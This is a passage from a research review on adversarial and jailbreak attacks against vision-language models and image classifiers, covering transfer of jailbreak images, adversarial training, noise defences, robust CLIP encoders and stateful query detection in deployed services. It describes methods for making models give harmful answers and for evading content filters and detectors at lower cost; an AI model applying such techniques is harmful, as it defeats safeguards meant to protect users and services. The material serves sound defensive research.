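An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial model, but many companies fine-tune a public one. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) imitated these fine-tuned versions by randomly changing the encoder's weights while building the image. Ordinary adversarial images made on the public Qwen2-VL models rarely worked on fine-tuned versions, but images made with this method succeeded more than 86.5% of the time, even on versions fine-tuned for safety. However, the paper counted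 an answer as a success if it contained a set opening phrase and no refusal keywords, which doesn't show that the answer was harmful. The method also uses a text instruction that steers the model towards that phrase, so the success rate may not be due to the image alone.

### Similar failures elsewhere

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found poor transfer from Chameleon, an early-fusion model that turns images and text into the same kind of token. In tests on 80 harmful requests, images built on the 7-billion-parameter version had no effect on the 30-billion-parameter version and raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request. Images made for a single request transferred no better.

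The best text suffix from the same surrogate raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6 to 41.3%. Text attacks also transferred inconsistently. A suffix optimised on more requests reached only 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer. Chameleon converts images into tokens in a step that blocks gradients, so the researchers built the attack images using two smooth approximations of that step. When they restored the real step, the success rate on the surrogate itself fell from 70.0% to zero for images built with one approximation, so those images had no real chance of transferring. For images built with the other, it fell from 71.3% to 47.5%, so those could still have transferred.

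*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) reports more transfer, but it allowed 100 different images per request and counted a success if any of them worked. Its improved attack, built on LLaVA-1.5, succeeded on 28% to 92% of requests against three open models with connectors, and on 2% to 28% against two other open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. It succeeded on 6% to 19% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 5% against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Since each request got 100 tries, individual images almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

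The higher rates on open models are hard to interpret because the main comparison doesn't report how often the models comply without an attack, and one of them, LLaVA-1.6, answers many harmful requests even then. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the fragility of the images, since a tiny change to the surrogate's weights could stop an image from working. Searching for less fragile images raised success modestly, for example from 53% to 64% on one set of requests to the open model Idefics3.

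### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Some of the same researchers later proposed a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

The proof uses a network with output f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H internal values and w is a vector of output weights. A second network replaces these with Qᵀφ(x) and Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. The rotations cancel in the dot product, so both networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones.

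If the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ to the internal values, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For a given length, the δ that increases the first output most points along w. It changes the second output by cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation Q, cos θ is negative half the time, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal values. With 4,096 internal values, that is 1.2%.

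Experimental results matched this prediction. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, altered images transferred well, while perturbations inserted into internal layers mostly did not. In language models, the researchers placed freely chosen vectors in front of the request. These vectors did not transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. Cosine similarities between the internal vectors of the fine-tuned versions were above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models.

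Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to vision-language models by treating text as the input and the image as a disturbance of the language model's internal state. Text suffixes built on two of 16 such models transferred to the others at rates from 0 to 100%. No two of the models they could compare had similar image vectors after the connector. When the researchers bypassed the connector and optimised its output vectors directly, the attacks transferred, which again suggests that the connector is the obstacle.

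However, the theorem doesn't cover this case. All these models receive the same pixels, so an altered picture is formally an attack on the input, and it would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function. The failures show that the models compute different functions on such images, even if they agree on ordinary photographs. The rotation example only illustrates that an attack on one model may have little effect on another that encodes the same information differently.

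### Why embedding matching can still succeed

Attacks such as M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack often exceed 60% on commercial models. The experiments with jailbreak images differ from them in several ways.

| | Embedding matching | Universal jailbreak images |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | a new image for each pair of pictures | one image for many requests |
| Required result | a changed description | a harmful answer to a request the model should refuse |
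| Optimised through | image encoders | whole vision-language models |
| Perturbation | usually up to 16/255 | no limit |

Two of these differences explain little. Rando and colleagues' single-request images also failed to transfer, so the need to cover many requests is not the main obstacle. The jailbreak images had no perturbation limit, which should have helped them transfer.

The other two differences probably matter more, and they are hard to separate. Embedding matching moves a picture's vector to where an ordinary picture of, say, sheep would be. Any good vision-language model has learned to describe pictures in that region, so its own connector and language model produce the description the attacker wants. A jailbreak image has no ordinary picture to imitate, so the search has to find some pattern that pushes the language model towards compliance, and that pattern can depend on details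 of one connector.

Schaeffer and colleagues' review of earlier attacks is consistent with this account. In three of the four papers it lists with clear claims of transfer, the attacks aimed to produce a wrong description or a chosen output, though one of the three also included jailbreaks. In the fourth, Niu and colleagues attempted only jailbreaks, but they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success and did not report success rates without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of that paper's example requests to the same victim model without an image, the model gave nearly the same harmful answer.

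None of these studies changed one row of the table at a time while keeping the models fixed, so this way of reconciling their results remains an inference. Even if jailbreak images fail to transfer, models are not protected from attacks that make them describe images wrongly. Wrong descriptions can defeat a safety system by themselves, as when O-Attack made GPT-5.5 overlook most unsafe pictures.

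### Counterexamples from 2026

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, to build one universal image that transferred to several other models. Their attack, UltraBreak, also rewords the request. The table shows success rates on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

| Victim model | No attack | Reworded text only | Text and image |
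|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The image caused most of the effect on the first three models and almost none on LLaVA-1.6. On three small commercial models, average success rose from 20% to 32% on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. That comparison has no text-only result, so the image's share of the gain is unknown.

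UltraBreak restricts the image to patterns that survive small changes in position, angle and size. On a second set of requests, removing the restrictions raised success on the surrogate from 82% to 90% but lowered the average on the other models from 72% to 52%. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that unrestricted images overfit. The restricted images also developed shapes resembling letters. Vision-language models learn to read text in pictures, so Cui and colleagues suggest that different models may respond similarly to such shapes.

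*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on newer models. Images built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 70% of requests against InternVL3.5-8B and 79% against Gemma-3-12B, where plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time. The rates were 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method trains small classifiers on each victim model's earlier replies and uses them to guide the search, so this is not pure transfer. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, success on InternVL fell to 39%.

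The commercial results also depend on what counts as harmful. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests for financial advice but 21% of requests about illegal activity. Cui and colleagues left financial, legal and health advice out of one of their tests because these topics can produce misleadingly high success rates. Zhang and colleagues give no results for plain requests to the two commercial models, so it is uncertain how much the images contributed there. A universal version of their attack worked for 34 of 40 new requests on its surrogate model and 22 of 40 on InternVL.

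### What a failed transfer can establish

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones. Their result is still more informative than most failures. The attack itself worked, since the images succeeded on the surrogate models for unseen requests. The comparisons between near-identical models also identify conditions under which this kind of attack does transfer.

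A failed transfer cannot show that a model is safe from better attacks. Cui and colleagues tested two attacks, UMK and UltraBreak, with the same surrogate and the same AdvBench requests. UMK, an earlier attack that combines an image with text, succeeded on 70% of requests on the surrogate but only 0.4% on Qwen-VL-Chat. UltraBreak succeeded on 72% of the requests on Qwen-VL-Chat.

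## Tests of hardened models

Most of the victims so far had ordinary training. The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, which trains it on images that an attack has just altered. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the problem as

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is a white-box attack on the current model. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer even on the attacked image. Developers approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD and then take one ordinary training step. Because those few steps may miss the worst perturbation, the finished model carries no guarantee and needs testing.

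A linear classifier shows why hardening a model lowers its accuracy on clean images. Suppose the classes are y = +1 and y = −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the margin y(w·x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁. If the input value xᵢ averages μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, a weight wᵢ adds at most |wᵢμᵢ| to the average margin, and the attack subtracts ε|wᵢ|, so the weight raises the average margin under attack only if |μᵢ| is larger than ε. Adversarial training therefore discards input values with a smaller |μᵢ|, although they help on clean images.

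### Thirteen attacks on adversarially trained models

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 untargeted black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Nine were transfer attacks, including momentum, random resizing and LGV, which trains the surrogate further to collect many versions of it. Two, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, relied only on queries. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, were hybrids. BASES adjusts the weights of ten surrogates according to the victim model's outputs, while TREMBA uses surrogates to learn a small space of promising perturbations and then searches it with queries.

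The table shows success rates when all the surrogates had ordinary training. AutoAttack shows how many errors a stronger search finds.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened ConvNeXt-B | Hardened Swin-B | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
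| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | – | 43.8% | 28.0% | 27.1% | 26.0% |

Adversarial training nearly stopped the attacks that rely on ordinary surrogates. Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, did best on every hardened model in the table. Its starting figure is less certain than the others because the paper also reports a 79% success rate for it at 16/255 with twice the queries.

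The hardened models still have many adversarial examples that these attacks miss. AutoAttack fooled the hardened ResNet-50 on 43.8% of images at the same budget, nearly three times as many as Square Attack. In a further test, apparently at 16/255, doubling the queries helped little, raising TREMBA's success on the hardened ResNet-50 from 32.7% to 37.8% and BASES's from 13.8% to 14.1%.

Swin-B, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, allow an unusually fair comparison because each has about 88 million parameters and the same team hardened both with the same kind of training. Square Attack fooled them at almost the same rate, so attention gave no visible advantage in this test. The test covered only hardened models, and two ordinarily trained ones could still differ.

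The published figures allow an estimate of how much hardening reduces accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack had a 43.8% success rate against the hardened ResNet-50, which classified 35.0% of images correctly under attack. If that success rate counts only images the model first classified correctly, its clean accuracy was about 62% (0.350/(1 − 0.438)), compared with 76% to 80% for ordinary versions of ResNet-50. The same calculation gives about 80% for the hardened Swin-L, a much larger model with extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

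White-box rankings were a fair guide to black-box rankings, with one important exception. An ensemble of a hardened Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXt ranked second against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks built on ordinary surrogates transferred to the ConvNeXt. An earlier benchmark, *RoBIC* (2021), found a negative correlation between white-box and black-box robustness, but it compared mostly ordinary models, so the two results need not conflict.

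### Attacking with a hardened surrogate

In all these attacks, the attacker ignored the defence. An attacker who suspects adversarial training can adapt by choosing a hardened surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tried this with a hardened WideResNet, and added a hardened Swin-B for the attacks that use ensembles. The average success rate against hardened victims rose by about six percentage points. Against Swin-L, the success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies one surrogate to imitate several, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

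Using hardened surrogates restored only a small part of the success the attacks had lost, and even the 12.6% may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the surrogates for BASES included a Swin-B from the same team as the victim, with the same kind of training. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the hardened surrogates reduced success by 35 points on average, and BASES dropped from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained therefore has to guess which kind of surrogate to use or try both.

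A larger budget makes hardened surrogates far more dangerous, as the 16/255 attacks in *Defense That Attacks* showed.

### Why noise confuses a query attack

Some defences add fresh random noise to every query without changing the model's weights. The defences in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) add it to the image. The defence in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the values inside the network.

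The noise works because score attacks rely on tiny differences. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.30 and the attacker's probe lowers that lead by 0.0005. Noise that moves the lead by 0.005 hides the effect of the probe but almost never changes the label.

Let the attacker compare L(x + hu) with L(x), where u is a random vector with standard normal entries and g is the gradient. The difference is about h(g·u), which has a typical size of h‖g‖. If the defender adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the two queries, the noise changes the difference by a typical √2σ‖g‖. The length of the gradient cancels, so the chance that the noise reverses the sign of the difference depends only on the ratio of σ to h:

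P(wrong sign) = (1/π) arctan(√2σ/h).

When the defender adds noise with σ = 0.01, or about 2.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, the attacker gets the sign wrong 48% of the time with probes of size h = 0.001, which is close to chance. The error rate falls to 30% for h = 0.01 and 9% for h = 0.05. Qin and colleagues likewise found that how well the defence works depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's.

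Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar result for noise inside the network, except that the ratio is multiplied by a second one, the length of the loss gradient at the noisy layer divided by its length at the image. In their measurements, this second ratio grew as the image moved towards an adversarial example, so the noise disrupted the attack more as it progressed.

### Noise on vision transformers

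Nguyen and colleagues tuned the noise so that it lowered clean accuracy by two or three points, and ran several attacks on ImageNet models. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly after 10,000 queries.

| Victim model | Clean, no defence | Square: none | Square: input noise | Square: feature noise | NES: none | NES: input noise | NES: feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
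| ViT | 79.2 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| DeiT | 82.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 0.8 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 4.3 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| VGG19 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 28.4 |

Noise protected the transformers much better than it protected the convolutional networks. This is probably because transformers tolerate random noise better, as in the patch-removal experiments of Shi and colleagues, so the defender can add more of it for the same loss of accuracy. Feature noise protected all four models better than input noise against Square Attack, but only by two or three points on the transformers.

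How well noise protects a model can depend on where the defender adds it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the Bandits attack on ViT-B/16 with a limit of 1,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 76.5% of images without a defence, 69.2% with noise added to the output scores and 25.1% with noise added to the input. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead makes parts of the transformer random, and reports an effective defence with little loss of performance.

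Noise and adversarial training complement each other. On a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with feature noise alone and 77.8% with both. However, the attack was fixed, and noise is a much weaker defense against an attacker who knows about it.

### Averaging repeated queries

The simplest adaptation is to send each image M times and average the outputs, which shrinks the noise by a factor of √M. With σ = h = 0.01 and M = 10, the chance of a wrong sign falls from 30% to 13%, but each comparison takes ten times as many queries.

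Averaging replies helps Square Attack even though it leaves fewer search steps. Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with input noise and 95.3% clean accuracy. With 1,000 queries, accuracy under attack was 52.9% without averaging and 35.0% when the attacker averaged ten replies per step, which left a tenth as many steps. With 10,000 queries and averaging, accuracy fell to 13.3%. In a nearly identical setting without averaging, 10,000 queries left accuracy at 48.8%, so most of the drop came from averaging rather than the extra queries. Feature noise held up slightly better, at 21.1%.

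Averaging barely helped NES, which left accuracy above 90% in every version. NES already averages over many random directions, and repeating an old direction removes no more noise than trying a new one.

These tests used only convolutional networks, so it is uncertain how far averaging weakens input or feature noise defenses on a vision transformer. Another adaptation, raising Square Attack's square-size setting from 0.1 to 0.3, did work on a transformer. It lowered the accuracy under attack of a CIFAR-10 ViT with input noise from 69.3% to 47.1%, which is consistent with the formula for larger probes.

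Javeri and colleagues tested averaging on ViT-B/16 against two defences that alter the output scores. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts the scores so that they often point a search in the wrong direction. Their own Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) chooses scores whose apparent gradient disagrees with the true one. AAA looked better under the fixed ℓ∞ Square Attack, which had a success rate of 26.7% against AAA and 33.8% against GCD. They then adapted the attack in two ways, one that averages ten replies and one called Pendulum. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images with AAA and 30.1% with GCD, which reversed the ranking. Averaging alone did not help against GCD because GCD returns the same scores every time.

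GCD does not change the predicted class, but it moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, which matters to users who need the confidence scores. Such defences also do not protect against attackers who ignore the scores. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the SignFlip attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, the model's accuracy was 20.5% with no defence, 20.4% with AAA and 85.5% with input noise.

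### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing, which Shao and colleagues used to compare architectures, classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. This rules out adversarial examples near the image, whereas the defences above only make them harder to find.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the top class on 90% of noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of copies. The shift does the most harm if the copies that get the top class lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards the other side. In that worst case, the share of copies with the top class becomes

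Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(0.9). With σ = 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The argument never mentions how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it covers queries, transfer and full access to the weights. The only uncertainty is statistical, since the model estimates the 90% from a finite sample.

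A change of 16/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of about 24.3, or 38 times the certified radius of 0.64. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 0.64 changes each value by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate therefore does not cover full-strength transfer attacks at 16/255, or even the 4/255 attacks in *RobustBlack*, whose ℓ2 size can reach 6.1. A smoothed model might still resist these attacks, but only testing can show whether it does. To certify a radius of 24.3 with the same 90% majority, the defender would need noise with σ = 19, which is 19 times the range from black to white and would erase the picture.

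The guaranteed radius is closer to the distortions of the best ℓ2 attacks. HopSkipJump's median distortion on an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.84 after 20,000 queries, only slightly larger than that radius. But even at σ = 0.5, the noise is so strong that a classifier needs special training or a noise-removal step. Each prediction also requires many passes through the model.

### Robust image encoders

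Developers of vision-language models can harden just the image encoder. TeCoA applies adversarial training to CLIP on ImageNet, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes it as the first such method for vision-language models. During training, an attack tries to move each image's vector away from the vector of its class caption, and the training moves it back.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this. The training considers only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort everything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the picture's vector, while models such as LLaVA use the whole vector. Their method, FARE, needs no captions or labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, FARE minimises

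max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

The fine-tuned encoder should give every altered image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and any caption changes by at most twice the distance between these two vectors, divided by the length of the original vector. If that distance is at most 5% of the original vector's length, no cosine changes by more than 0.1. The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, and the encoder can then be used in LLaVA without retraining.

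On 13 other classification datasets, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a white-box attack at 4/255. The version trained with TeCoA at 4/255 averaged 54.2% on clean images and 31.9% under attack, and the version trained with FARE at 4/255 averaged 61.1% and 32.4%. FARE was about as robust as TeCoA but lost 12 points of accuracy on clean images instead of 19.

Wang and colleagues avoided more of this loss by training a CLIP model on altered images from the start, using web-scale data. Their model, ΔCLIP, scored 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, compared with 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE. ΔCLIP is also larger than FARE and takes higher-resolution images, so training from scratch may not account for the whole gain.

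### Whether the protection survives in the full model

Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The number after each name is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255. The transfer attack used images crafted against OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Both attacks had a budget of 4/255.

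| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Fixed attack: transferred images | Adapted attack: white-box on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 102.5 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 93.5 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 40.9 |

The transferred images did not lower the hardened models' scores. The scores were slightly higher than on clean images, probably because the attack tests used a sample of 500 images. When the attack used the hardened model's own gradients, the captions lost most of their quality. The mildly trained FARE encoder did best on transferred images, but the strongly trained one did best under the adapted attack.

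Schlarmann and colleagues published their encoders, so a black-box attacker could use one as a surrogate. Their transfer test did not include this attack, so its result is an optimistic estimate of robustness. The white-box column gives a pessimistic estimate, because a black-box attacker would not have the exact gradients.

A white-box attack at 4/255 meant to make LLaVA write an exact sentence always succeeded with ordinary CLIP and never with the two encoders trained against attacks of that size. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that such attacks largely succeeded against FARE at 8/255.

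Malik and colleagues also compared FARE with an encoder of the same size trained on altered web images and their captions. The table shows caption scores averaged over two datasets under white-box attacks at 8/255. The stronger attack tries several reference captions and uses more computation on images that survive earlier attempts.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Single attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
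| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| FARE, 4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Hardened on web images and captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Same, with adversarial training in LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

FARE lost two thirds of its apparent robustness under a stronger attack, while the web-trained encoder lost about a third. The encoder hardened only on ImageNet classification did worst among the hardened encoders, so robustness in classification carries over poorly to captioning. Starting from a robust encoder also matters for further training. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its score under the stronger attack fell to zero. Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse.

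Adding noise to each input image can protect an ordinary LLaVA without any retraining. When Malik and colleagues did this, performance under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models. The defense still worked against an attacker who averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the adversarial image while building it, but not against a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

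Hardened encoders help most against faint ℓ∞ perturbations. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not protect against other kinds, such as ℓ2 changes and visible patches. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on natural variations in most cases. Fine-tuning methods are still changing, and *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) again tests its encoder by swapping it into LLaVA. A developer who makes that swap may lose accuracy on the unusual pictures that ordinary users send.

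## Evidence from deployed services: cost, detection and real attackers

Most of the query attacks described so far ran against models that answered every query and never blocked anyone. A deployed service can charge for queries, return very little information, suspend accounts and compare each new image with earlier ones.

### Google Cloud Vision in 2018

Ilyas and colleagues tested their 2018 attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. For each image, the service returned up to ten labels with confidence scores. The scores did not sum to one, the number of labels varied, and Google published no list of possible labels. An attacker who started from a photograph of skiers and wanted the label "dog" would have seen no score for "dog" to increase.

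The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog and moved it gradually towards the photograph of the skiers. They kept each move small enough for "dog" to stay on the list, and between moves they used the NES estimator to raise that label's score. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "Dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, twice that of their ImageNet tests. They published only one image, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed.

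In their tests on Inception-v3, attacks needed far more queries when the model returned less information. The median was 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Another provider, Clarifai, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500. At that price, the three attacks would have cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per image. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

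### What services return now

Researchers have since attacked several services that return less information. The commercial adult-content detector described below gives only a grade from 1 to 5. Chatbots answer in text and often provide no log-probabilities. The change is not uniform, since photo-tagging apps already returned labels without scores in 2018.

Ordinary image files store colour values in whole steps, which also hampers label-only attacks because they usually locate the decision boundary to within a small fraction of a step. If a change of direction brings the boundary closer by less than one step, the attacker cannot measure the improvement and may discard the new direction.

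### Why some queries cost more than others

A filter for forbidden images treats its users differently depending on what they upload. Thousands of holiday photographs cause no trouble, but a few forbidden images can get an account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

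where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number that the filter classifies as forbidden, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag.

They measured both counts for untargeted label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating the original class as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median ℓ2 distortion of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distortion of 8/255.

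| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

OPT made more than twice as many queries as Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged queries. Even RayS, the most efficient attack in the table, triggered 244 flags for one image. Score attacks look worse by this measure because they usually start from the forbidden image, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

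Label-only attacks use many of their queries to measure the distance to the decision boundary. A binary search over 1,000 possible distances takes about ten queries, and about half of them are flagged. An attacker who approaches the boundary in small steps from the unflagged side triggers only one flag but may need hundreds of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues modified several attacks in this way, so that they trigger fewer flags but use more queries in total.

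They tested the original and modified versions of RayS on a commercial detector of adult content, using 200 ImageNet images that an open classifier had confidently labelled as unsafe. Grades of 4 and 5 counted as flags. To reach a median distortion of 32/255, which is visible, RayS needed 225 queries with 172 flags, and the modified version needed 311 queries with 79 flags. If an ordinary query costs one unit and a flag costs 1,000 more, the totals are

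- RayS: 225 + 172 × 1,000 = 172,225 units
- modified RayS: 311 + 79 × 1,000 = 79,311 units.

If every query cost the same, RayS would be the cheaper attack, because the modified version needs 86 more queries. But the modified version also triggers 93 fewer flags, so it becomes cheaper once each flag adds more than about 0.9 units of cost.

The trade is much less favourable for ℓ2 attacks. On ResNet-50, the modified HopSkipJump reduced flags from 953 to about 610 but raised total queries from 1,752 to about 1.1 million. By the same calculation, the modification saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, so the modification could lower or raise the attack's total cost.

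They also estimate how many accounts the flags would use up. Facebook's rules imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations, so 172 flags would use up about 25 accounts and 79 flags about 12. These figures are rough because an attacker could wait out a one-day restriction, and Facebook could link the accounts. The detector in the test charged the same price for every query and suspended nobody.

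### Stateful detection

A service can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful detection stores a compact record of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. Comparing the images directly is too slow. In a test reported in *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), checking one 224 by 224 image against a million others took 23 minutes.

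1. Round the colour values to coarse steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Take every run of 50 consecutive values in the image and convert each run into a short code with a secret, one-way function (a hash).
3. Keep the 50 highest codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag the query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any single earlier query.

The threshold of 25 controls the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. When it flags a query, the service could ban the account, return misleading answers or reject the query. Li and colleagues chose rejection, because attackers can open new accounts and a wrongly rejected image does little harm to an ordinary user.

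Blacklight detected all the attacks in tests of five attack methods on four datasets. On ImageNet, it detected four of the methods after an average of two to seven queries and Boundary Attack, whose early queries differ more from one another, after an average of 48. When the system rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. But for some methods, fewer than half of the runs would have finished within that limit even without the defence.

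Detecting an attack once does not stop an attacker who can continue from another account. An earlier stateful detector detected every attack on CIFAR-10 but flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, because it cleared its memory after each detection. Attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. On the same dataset, Blacklight flagged 69% of Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of the queries from the other attack methods.

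*AdvQDet* (2024), a later detector, compares images using a CLIP image encoder trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture. Across seven attacks and five datasets, it detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five.

### False alarms

Blacklight's false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on the standard test sets. At that rate, a service that receives ten million images a day could still reject up to 10,000 harmless ones, and if attacks are rare, most flags would be false. Standard test sets also contain mostly unrelated photographs, while real users upload bursts of nearly identical pictures, which can trigger false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes these false alarms to comparing each new query with one earlier query at a time.

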